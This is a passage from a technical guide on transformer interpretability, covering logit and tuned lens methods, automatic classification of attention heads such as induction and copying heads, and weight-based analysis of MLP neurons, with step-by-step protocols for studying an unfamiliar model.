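| Missing multiplier or cap on the final scores | same ranking, wrong probabilities |
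| Wrong attention window | none on texts shorter than the window |

The third row describes the multiplier fault in llama.cpp's port of Grok-2. A list of readings by depth would probably have revealed this fault early on. The lens helps most with faults like this one, where the loss is bad and the analyst needs to know where to look.

Reading intermediate predictions is less useful for finding faults in the early layers, because predictions from those layers are often meaningless even in a correct model. A reconstruction with a low loss may be correct even if its early layers are unreadable.

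### Failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The GPT-Neo family was an early example of the logit lens failing. nostalgebraist reported the failure in 2021 and tried keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this helped only partly. In their example, GPT-Neo-2.7B gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The lens also did badly on BLOOM and on OPT-125M, where the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. This may be partly because, in a model with tied embeddings, the residual stream starts out as the input token's own unembedding row.

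Even plausible readings can be systematically off. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final probabilities. If the lens only lacked information, the two averages should roughly agree, with each token about as common in one as in the other. They measured the gap with KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

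Here $p(v)$ is the average final probability of token $v$, and $q_\ell(v)$ is its average probability under the lens at layer $\ell$. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives a typical token in the model's output about one sixteenth of its average final probability. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, despite the models' very different sizes.

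A bias towards common tokens can make early readings look better than they are. The stored bias in GPT-2's final LayerNorm gives each token a fixed score, whatever the text. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a correlation of 0.656 between these scores and log token frequency. Subtracting them worsened the target tokens' logit lens rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910.

The lens works on many newer models, though mainly in the later layers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, applied it to four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 500 yes-or-no questions. Readings for questions with different answers separated almost entirely in the second half of the network. The full set of probabilities came within 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) of the final output only in the last one to three layers. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that layer-by-layer patterns differ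 enough between models to limit a method that relies on them to pick out factual answers. An unfamiliar model's predictions may therefore not change as smoothly across layers as GPT-2's do.

### How the tuned lens works

Belrose and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. The later layers may add a vector whose average is far from zero, so leaving it out would give the unembedding an input unlike any it received in training. The directions that carry information may also change with depth. In Pythia 12B, the covariance of the residual coordinates changed gradually from layer to layer, apart from two outlier coordinates that appeared at layer 4 and dominated the measurements.

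Their tuned lens has a correction for each problem:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(x_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of what the later layers add, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates the layer's directions into those of the last layer. The researchers freeze the model and train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the average KL divergence from the model's final probabilities to those of the lens:

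$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens},\ell}\bigr)\bigr]$$

Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ as zero, so the tuned lens is initially identical to the logit lens. Weight decay then discourages unnecessary departures from the logit lens.

Training a tuned lens takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of $2^{18}$ tokens, or about 66 million tokens, and could train a full set of lenses in under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. At a width of 4,096, each layer's lens has about 16.8 million parameters. A separate unembedding for each layer would be much larger, and when Belrose and colleagues tried this, it needed more training and often reached a worse perplexity.

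The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B and lower perplexity on all the models tested. On BLOOM 560M, its perplexity was lower whether or not both lenses kept the model's last layer. Its perplexity also varied less across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B.

A lens trained on one model often also works on models fine-tuned from it. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, its predictions diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of a lens trained on Vicuna, and on conversations the difference was not significant. An analyst who has identified a checkpoint's parent may therefore be able to use the parent's lens. If someone has rotated the checkpoint's residual stream by $R$, the analyst first has to replace $A_\ell$ with $R^\top A_\ell R$ and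 $b_\ell$ with $b_\ell R$.

### Predictions that the model may not have made yet

Training makes the lens more accurate, but a trained map could infer the final answer from clues in the residual stream before the model has computed it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that information an analyst can decode may play no causal role in the model's prediction. They apply this warning to the logit lens too.

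Belrose and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They trained the lens on the model's own probabilities instead of the correct next tokens, so it gained nothing from learning facts the model didn't know. They also ran two causal tests.

For the first test, the researchers searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens. To remove a direction, they set the stream's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions inside the model and measured how much its final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the effects on the lens and on the model was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. In the second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the stream's components along the ten most influential directions at one token with their values from another text,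 then compared the resulting changes in the lens's prediction and the model's output. These changes were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These tests show that the lens relies on information that affects the model's output, but not that the model has already made the prediction. Suppose a model has to name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, and a middle layer contains "Mars" but not yet "red". A tuned lens could learn to translate "Mars" into "red". Removing the "Mars" direction would then make "red" less likely in both the lens and the model, so the lens would pass the first test while wrongly indicating that the layer already contains "red".

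Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues observed this pattern in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). On a prompt that leads from "Mars" to "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens gave only fragments of words until about 58%, then "Mars", and then "red". The intermediate words sometimes appeared in the tuned lens's readings at lower ranks.

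They also tested six sets of prompts where the model needs a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than the logit lens. It did worst where the next token was only a full stop or a line break, as one would expect from a lens trained to predict the next token. Barez and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

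They also found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, $A_\ell$ was effectively the identity, and the tuned lens's advantage came entirely from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. A better score in an early layer may therefore reflect nothing about the text the model is reading. In the invented example, if the later layers add (21, 6) on average, the tuned lens adds this to the early vector (3, 4) to get (24, 10), and gives " Paris" a probability of 85%. But the opposite vector, (−3, −4), becomes (18, 2), and " Paris" still comes first.

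Gurnee and colleagues prefer a third method, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change to the residual vector affects the final vectors at the same and later tokens, then average this over 1,000 texts into a single matrix that replaces $A_\ell$. The Jacobian lens recovered more intermediate concepts than the other two lenses on all six sets of prompts, but was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, suggests that this is because a map fitted to the output picks up everything that tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute, while a very small change to the vector does little to make those layers compute them.

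The contrast Gurnee and colleagues draw between the correlational tuned lens and their own causal Jacobian lens is less sharp than it sounds. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites work that treats the Jacobian lens as approximately a least-squares fit from the intermediate vector to the output. By Stein's lemma, the average Jacobian equals the least-squares map if the inputs are Gaussian. Real residual vectors have outlier coordinates and are not Gaussian, and the tuned lens minimizes KL divergence instead of squared error, so the two lenses are not equivalent. The results on intermediate concepts are therefore a better basis for comparing them than the labels "correlational" and "causal." The Jacobian lens is also not always an improvement, and the GPT-2 replication found it worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

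The tuned lens is better for estimating how early the stream contains enough information to predict the output. The logit lens is safer for finding out what a middle layer has computed so far, where it gives readable results. If the tuned lens shows an answer at an earlier layer than the logit lens does, it is safer to treat that as a hypothesis.

### Visual tokens, where tuning hardly helped

A trained lens can also do worse than an untrained one. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied language models that receive an image as a series of visual tokens, one for each patch. They used GPT-5 to judge how often the top five words from a lens described the patch or the image around it. They trained tuned lenses for four pairs of language model and image encoder, using about 1.15 million visual tokens.

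Tuning improved results for one pair, Llama 3 with SigLIP, by 1.8 percentage points from 7.1%, and lowered them for the other three. The biggest drop was for OLMo with CLIP, where the logit lens had worked best. Its average fell by 9.1 points from 34.3%, with drops of 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31.

The training target probably explains much of this. Krojer and colleagues trained each pair to write captions, so its predictions at the visual tokens themselves never counted towards the loss. A tuned lens for those tokens therefore learns to match an output that was never trained to describe the image. Their own method compares each visual token with stored vectors from about three million captions instead of using the unembedding. Averaged over 15 models, it gave interpretable results for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Anyone using a lens on unusual inputs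 should first check whether the model's final prediction at that position is meaningful.

### A protocol for an unfamiliar model

1. **Check the last layer.** Apply the logit lens to the residual vector after the last layer and compare the scores with the model's own output. They should match up to rounding error. If they don't, the lens code has the wrong normalization, unembedding or score adjustment, and none of the other readings are reliable. A match shows only that the lens copies the reconstruction's final steps correctly, so the reconstruction still has to pass a loss test.

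2. **Compare with a random baseline.** Read every layer on a few hundred texts, then score each reading against the output for a different text. Whatever success remains comes from common tokens and fixed biases. If the analyst is measuring a particular direction, such as the difference between the "yes" and "no" rows of the unembedding, random directions of the same length make a good comparison. Chlenski and colleagues measured how closely models agreed on the effect of deleting a sentence from a question. At the last layer, the squared correlation was about 0.40 along the answer direction and 0.11 along random ones, so roughly a quarter of the agreement had nothing to do with the answer.

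3. **Train a lens.** Start with $b_\ell$ alone, then train $A_\ell$ as well, and test both on text that the training did not include. If the full lens is no better than $b_\ell$ alone, it has learned nothing about how that layer represents the text. Keep the logit lens's readings next to the tuned ones. A word that appears only in the tuned readings may be an inference by the lens.

4. **Test by intervention.** Suppose a middle layer seems to contain "France" when the model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. The direction for token $t$ is $(g \odot u_t)A_\ell^\top$, where $u_t$ is its unembedding row and $A_\ell$ is the identity for the logit lens. Exchange the stream's components along the "France" and "Italy" directions, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Then exchange "Paris" and "Rome" at the same layer. If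 the model has identified the country but not yet the capital, the first exchange should have the larger effect. Gurnee and colleagues found this in the middle layers of Claude, but the outside reviewer found that the two exchanges were about equally effective on some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B. If neither exchange does anything, the model may still use the concept, because another copy of it elsewhere in the network could be enough to produce the answer.

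## Classifying attention heads automatically

The logit lens shows which tokens an intermediate vector makes likely, but not which components made them likely. A model such as Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, too many to study by hand, so researchers sort heads into types with automatic tests. Some of these tests use a head's attention patterns, and others use only its weights.

### Common types of head

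| Type | Where the head attends | What it adds to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the token just before the current one | information about that token |
| Induction | the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token | a higher score for the attended token |
| Copying | varies | a higher score for the attended token |
| Copy-suppressing | often a token that the model already expects to predict | a lower score for that token |
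| Retrieval | the place in the text that holds a requested item | that item |
| First-token | mostly the first token, whatever it is | usually little |

The types overlap, because some describe where a head attends and others describe what it writes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) defines an induction head by both. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "Harry", an induction head attends from the current token to the earlier "Potter" and raises the score for "Potter" as the next token. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has already marked the earlier "Potter" as following "Harry".

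### Scores from attention patterns

The standard test for induction uses random tokens, so that grammar and familiar phrases can't guide the head. The sequence has a start token at position 0 and then the same $N$ random tokens twice. If $a_{t,j}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $j$, the induction score is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} a_{t,\,t-N+1}$$

*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses this formula with $N = 50$ and averages over 40 sequences. A perfect induction head scores 1. For example, at position 51, where the first random token appears again, it puts all its attention on position 2, which holds the token that followed that token the first time.

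The previous-token and first-token scores are simpler averages over a text whose last position is $T$:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} a_{t,\,t-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} a_{t,0}$$

Published scores with the same name are not always comparable. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calculates its "prefix matching score" from attention to the token after the earlier occurrence, as above. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the same name for attention to the earlier occurrence itself. By that definition, a head that only attends to earlier copies of the current token would score highly.

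These scores don't measure what a head writes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested copying in GPT-2 small by taking the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding row of the correct next token in a repeated sequence. The head promotes that token if the result is positive and suppresses it if the result is negative. Heads 5.5 (layer 5, head 5) and 6.9 (layer 6, head 9) had two of the five highest induction scores and were among the 20 heads that most promoted the correct token.

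To find retrieval heads, a researcher can hide a codeword in a text and ask the model for it later. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, did this with a 51-million-parameter model. In one training run, four heads gave the codeword 42 to 95 times as much attention as they gave the average other position. Removing all four reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that retrieval heads barely overlap with "symbolic induction heads", which continue abstract patterns such as ABA.

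### How much depends on the threshold

Scores vary continuously, so the number of heads of each type depends on the cut-off. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads have an induction score of 0.3 or more, and the highest score is 0.98. Scores also depend on the test tokens. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained character-level models on Python code, English and romaji (Japanese in Latin letters). No head in the English or romaji model reached 0.3 on uniformly random characters, but one head in each of these two models reached it when Kundu drew the characters according to their frequency in the training text.

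Xu measures selectivity, which is the attention to the target position divided by a baseline for other positions. Xu defines the baseline as uniform attention but reports selectivities above 27,000 in sequences of 256 tokens, where that formula could not exceed 255, so the calculation probably uses the measured average attention to other positions. Xu labels each head with the type for which its selectivity is highest, provided that selectivity is at least 30. This cut-off is much stricter on short texts, since it requires 38% of the head's attention in a 50-token context but only about 11% in a 256-token context. In the 256-token context, a score of 0.3 corresponds to a selectivity of about 109.

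Ablation can help choose a cut-off. In Pythia 1B, Xu found three heads with an induction selectivity of at least 50, and removing them produced 94% of the full effect on induction. Lowering the cut-off to 30 added three more heads, and removing all six produced the full effect.

Labeling each head only by its highest score can hide useful heads. In Pythia 410M and the models with about a billion active parameters, Xu's rule labeled at least 70% of heads as first-token. Some of these may also do induction, because an induction head usually attends to the first token when it has nothing to copy. Labels from a single measurement are also unstable. In a 124-million-parameter model, only 78–79% of Xu's previous-token and self-attention labels held at all five positions tested. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that labels agreed across different text samples for 77–87% of heads.

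### MAPS and the country-to-capital test

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, label heads without running the model. Their method, MAPS, translates a head's value–output product into the vocabulary:

$$M = E\,W_V W_O\,U^\top$$

Here $E$ is the embedding and $U$ the unembedding. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how much the head raises the score of token $t$ when it attends to token $s$. To test for a relation $R$, the analyst lists token pairs that express it and counts how often the second token is among the $k$ highest entries in the first token's row:

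$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (s,t) \text{ with } t \text{ in the top } k \text{ of row } s}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

For an invented example of width 2, let the embeddings be (1, 0) for "France", (0, 1) for "Egypt" and (1, 1) for "Chile", and the unembedding rows (0, 2) for "Paris", (2, 0) for "Cairo" and (1, 1) for "Santiago". The head has

$$W_VW_O = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

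It turns "France" into (0, 2), "Egypt" into (3, 0) and "Chile" into (3, 2), which gives these entries of $M$:

| | Paris | Cairo | Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Egypt | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Chile | 4 | 6 | 5 |

With $k = 1$, the head gets France and Egypt right but not Chile, so its score is 2/3. With $k = 2$, its score is 1. To test for suppression, the analyst looks for the lowest entries instead of the highest.

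Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama 3.1 models. The relations cover factual knowledge, grammar, translation and algorithmic operations such as finding a word's first letter. They could not test every relation in every model, because both words in a pair must be single tokens. For most relations, $k$ was 10, or 25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%.

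The Pythia vocabulary left 32 country–capital pairs, so a head could pass this low threshold with five correct capitals. Pythia 12B had 31 heads above the threshold, and the best one got 31 of the 32 capitals right (97%). Even with a threshold this low, chance matches are rare. When Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads with random matrices of similar mean and spread, none passed in five of the models. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 trained heads.

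The same matrix gives a test for copying without a word list. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $M$, the copying score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses an eigenvalue-based score that equals 1 for an ideal induction head. The calculation takes little compute because the nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of $W_OU^\top EW_V$, a square matrix whose width is only the head dimension.

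### Do the labels match what heads do?

Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output promoted "London". They then correlated these results with the MAPS scores across all heads. In a second test, they removed the highest-scoring heads and measured accuracy on tasks that require the relation. The table gives some results for Pythia 12B. In the first column of numbers, the head could attend only to the word itself.

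| Relation | Correlation, word only | Correlation, full context | Accuracy before | Without relation heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.93 | 0.89 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.92 | 0.80 | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| Word to first letter | 0.84 | 0.62 | 91% | 34% | 87% |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.85 | 0.74 | 88% | 46% | 86% |
| Copying a name | 0.86 | 0.57 | 100% | 24% | 100% |

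The correlations fall with full context because a head may attend to something else. For example, head 8.11 in GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88, computed from its weights. It copied only 23% of names in the "document" prompt, but 92% in a prompt with a request to repeat names.

The removal test supports the ranking of heads more than it supports the 15% threshold. For country to capital, Elhelo and Geva removed 75 heads, including lower-scoring ones, although only 31 had passed the threshold. Removal also had weaker effects in the largest model, Llama-3.1 70B. Removing 154 noun-to-pronoun heads left accuracy at 98%, and removing 133 country-to-language heads reduced it only from 96% to 90%. Other components may perform the same function. The heads could also still have acted earlier in the prompt, because Elhelo and Geva removed their output only at the last token.

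### Letting a language model write the descriptions

To find operations that are not on its list of relations, MAPS first identifies the tokens that a head amplifies most, by comparing the length of each embedding before and after multiplication by $W_VW_O$. For each of the top 30, it lists the five tokens that the head maps to most strongly. GPT-4o then describes the pattern or answers that there is none. One head in Pythia 6.9B mapped weeks to months and months to years.

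GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. Human raters checked 272 heads, and for 80% of them they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the raters could not see. These figures imply that more than a quarter of its descriptions were of heads with no visible pattern. Descriptions of real patterns were usually good, and raters called fewer than 2% of them poor.

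Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, asked a language model for Python programs instead of sentences. Each program receives a text and predicts the head's attention matrix. If $A$ is the real matrix and $\hat A$ the prediction, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

A program that describes a head's attention pattern can replace that pattern inside the model, which makes the description testable. Hayes and colleagues wrote one program for each of 1,664 heads in four models, for about \$150, and then chose the best program in the library for each head. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head. The average score for GPT-2 is 69% in the main text but 61% in the appendix, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

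Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised average perplexity by as little as 16%. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% when they replaced 5–10% of heads. But in TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of heads did no more harm than replacing them. Many of these heads mostly attend to the first token, so a very simple program scores well on them without explaining anything the model's predictions depend on.

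Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 even less help, providing only the middle blocks of the three character-level models, without embeddings. Claude had to find the induction and previous-token heads from the weights alone. It identified the measured induction head in all 15 runs. In every run on the Python model, it also labeled three other heads as induction heads, but these scored below the threshold, so only a quarter of its induction labels were right. It never found that model's strongest previous-token head, which is in layer 2, because it assumed that such heads occur only in layer 0. Kundu did not include an untrained model in this experiment, so it is unclear how often Claude would label heads that do nothing.

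Other methods start from different evidence. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) translates the singular vectors of the value–output product into tokens. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the query–key product and has a language model describe the singular vectors. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a 2024 method by Neo and colleagues starts from an MLP neuron that predicts a particular token, finds prompts that activate the neuron and describes the heads responsible for the activation.

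### What each route misses

Analyzing a head's weights can reveal how it handles inputs that a sample of text might not contain. MAPS found a head in GPT-2 XL that maps "Klingon" to "starship", which an attention test on news articles would almost certainly miss. But $M$ only describes what happens if the head attends to a token, not when it attends to it. Attention patterns show which tokens the head attends to in context, but only on the texts the analyst has tried.

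In another experiment by Kundu, Claude had to find the sycophantic model in pairs of fine-tuned Gemma models and name a head responsible. It chose the right model in all six runs from weights alone and in all six with access to attention patterns, but it named different heads. On new prompts, all six heads chosen with attention access attended to the user's suggestion much more in the sycophantic model. None of the six chosen from weights did, but Claude had chosen those heads for what they write, which an attention test can't measure.

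Induction is hard to see in one head's weights because it takes two heads. The analyst can measure how strongly an earlier head $a$ feeds the keys of a later head $b$:

$$\frac{\lVert W_V^aW_O^a\,W_K^bW_Q^{b\top}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_V^aW_O^a\rVert_F\;\lVert W_K^bW_Q^{b\top}\rVert_F}$$

A score well above that of random matrices suggests a connection. If head $a$ is a previous-token head and head $b$ copies, $b$ is a good candidate for an induction head. The score does not account for what the layers between them do.

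Three common design features complicate the weight route:

- RoPE doesn't affect $M$, but it means that the plain query–key product describes attention only at distance zero. To look for a previous-token head, the analyst should insert the rotation for a distance of one token and compare the result with other distances.
- With grouped-query attention, the value–output products of the heads in a group differ only in their output matrices. Elhelo and Geva found that grouped heads in Llama 3.1 often implement the same relation or its suppressive version. Four matching labels in one group are therefore not four independent findings.
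- The first MLP changes each token's vector before later heads read it. MAPS passes the embeddings through this MLP for all heads after layer 0. In Llama-3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva got better results without this step, so it is worth trying both versions.

MAPS also works less well in early layers, whose outputs may not yet correspond to words.

A single label may not describe some heads well. Of the heads that MAPS classified, between 11% (in Llama-3.1 70B) and 38% (in GPT-2 XL) had relations from more than one category. Cho and colleagues place heads in a continuous space instead of naming types, arguing that a list of types keeps growing and doesn't show how heads are related. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits weights into smaller components. In head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, a well-known previous-token head, it finds components that specifically link a name to the word after it.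 *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds that most components of the query and key matrices have weight in every head of a layer, which it describes as weak evidence that heads share computations.

### Labelling every head in an unfamiliar model

1. Check the head boundaries and the loss first. Then measure attention on repeated random tokens, ordinary text and retrieval prompts, using several positions and at least two draws of each. Keep every score, not just the highest.
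2. Find the noise floor. Xu measures attention to 500 randomly chosen positions and takes the 99th percentile. Run the same tests on a randomly initialized copy of the model, and set cut-offs that almost none of its heads pass.
3. Calculate the copying score and the MAPS relation scores for each head, and compare them with those of random matrices.
4. Record where a head attends separately from what it writes, and allow several labels. "Attends to the previous token, copies names" is more useful than either label alone.
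5. Label a head "unknown" if no score passes or if its label changes between draws. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls a head "diffuse" if it has no dominant pattern and its attention has an entropy of at least 3 bits, as much as an even spread over eight tokens. Such a head's function is still unknown. Expect this class to be large. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists types for only 44 heads in BLOOM-560M, about 12% of the total. Xu reports that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialized work, but that count includes only the top-ranked 21% of heads, so it can't show how many of the rest are unknown.
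6. Remove the heads with a given label as a group, and compare the effect with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. Testing heads one at a time can miss shared work. In Xu's retrieval experiment, removing any one of the four heads left accuracy at 60% or more.
7. Estimate the error rate separately for each label. Draw 50 heads with that label and have someone who doesn't know the label test them on new text. If 8 fail, the estimated error rate is 16%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 29%. With grouped-query attention, draw at most one head from each group. Test a sample of the unknown heads too, to see how many the procedure missed.

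An overall error rate can be misleading because first-token heads are common and easy to recognize. Suppose a model has 500 first-token labels, of which 2% are wrong, and 100 more informative labels, of which 20% are wrong. The overall error rate is only 5%.

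## Identifying what MLP layers and neurons do

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its MLP layers (about 96% in Grok-2, counting the experts), and one layer can have more than 10,000 neurons. As with attention heads, an analyst has to label the neurons with automatic tests, several of which need only the weights.

### Neurons as memory entries

The usual starting point is to treat each neuron as an entry in a memory, with an input direction that it responds to and an output direction that it writes. For a normalized input $x$, a plain MLP layer without biases computes

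$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \varphi(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ its output weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called these vectors keys and values. They are separate from the keys and values of attention.

Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 random neurons, they collected the 25 text fragments with the strongest response and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as fragments about TV shows. The neurons' outputs were harder to interpret. In layers 1–10, the token that a neuron's output vector $v_i$ promoted most was almost never the one that followed the neuron's top fragment. In later layers the rate rose to 3.5%, still low but far above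 chance (0.0004%). A layer's prediction also usually comes from several neurons combined. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron.

In a gated MLP, each neuron has two input directions:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \varphi(x\cdot k_i)\,(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

Here $k_i$ holds the gate weights and $u_i$ holds the up weights. The gate largely determines whether the neuron is active, and the sign of $x\cdot u_i$ determines whether the layer adds or subtracts $v_i$. The same neuron can therefore promote a word in one text and suppress it in another.

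### Which tokens a neuron promotes

Multiplying $v_i$ by the unembedding, as the logit lens does with the residual stream, gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) summarizes these effects with two statistics. Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values account for most of the spread. It is 3 for a normal distribution, but about 1,000 for a neuron that raises 10 of 10,000 tokens equally and leaves the rest alone. Skew shows whether the extreme values are mostly positive or negative. When kurtosis is high, positive skew indicates a prediction neuron, which promotes a small set of tokens, and negative skew indicates a suppression neuron.

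Gurnee and colleagues found that late MLP layers also suppress concepts, revising an earlier account in which MLP layers build predictions by promoting them. The suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress, so activity in a neuron that suppresses years is a sign that the next token may be a year. These neurons may serve to moderate guesses that are plausible but uncertain.

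In a gated MLP, skew alone can't separate prediction from suppression, because the sign of $v_i$ is arbitrary. The analyst also needs to know whether the neuron's activations are usually positive or negative. Kurtosis doesn't depend on the sign.

### Whether a neuron strengthens or erases what it detects

The angle between a neuron's input and output weights is a second clue to its function that can be computed from the weights alone. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) use these angles to sort gated neurons into six classes. They count two vectors as aligned if their cosine is above 0.5 and as opposite if it is below −0.5. For the gate, they consider only the cosine's absolute value.

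| Class | Up and output weights | Gate and output weights | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | aligned | aligned or opposite | strengthens the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | aligned | unrelated | strengthens it if the gate's condition holds |
| Depletion | opposite | aligned or opposite | weakens the direction it detects |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | weakens it if the gate's condition holds |
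| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned or opposite | adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the up weights |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | writes something else |

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction that they also read, rising to 50% in layers 7–11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The remaining 75% of the model's neurons are classified as orthogonal, but many of them show the same tendency, with cosines below the cut-off. Across all 12 models tested, the median cosine between up and output weights is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Park's trace signal for pairing matrices depends on the same dot products, so it may be weakest around the layers where the median changes sign.

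Before measuring these angles, the analyst should merge the normalization gain into the input weights and, in a Peri-LN model, also merge the output gain into the output weights. Otherwise the two vectors don't describe directions in the same residual stream.

A neuron's gate and up weights can represent the same concept even if they are orthogonal. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1), so a neuron can use both to detect that direction. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It makes detection more precise because the gate and up projections must both be positive to produce a strong positive response.

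An angle also doesn't determine what a neuron does in every context. One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B usually weakens the prediction "again". But after words such as "once", its gate input is slightly below zero, where SiLU gives a small negative number instead of zero. This reverses the sign of the output, so the neuron reinforces "again".

### Neurons that change the scale of the output

A few neurons in the last layer have large output weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 medium and suggested that it works through the final normalization. Such a neuron can make the model less confident without changing the ranking of tokens. Suppose the unembedding ignores the third coordinate of a model of width 3, and a neuron changes the final vector from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 4, 12). The vector's length rises from 5 to 13, so RMSNorm shrinks the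 first two coordinates, and therefore every score, to 5/13 of their previous size. A lead of 4 over the second-best token becomes about 1.5, and the odds between the two fall from about 55 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

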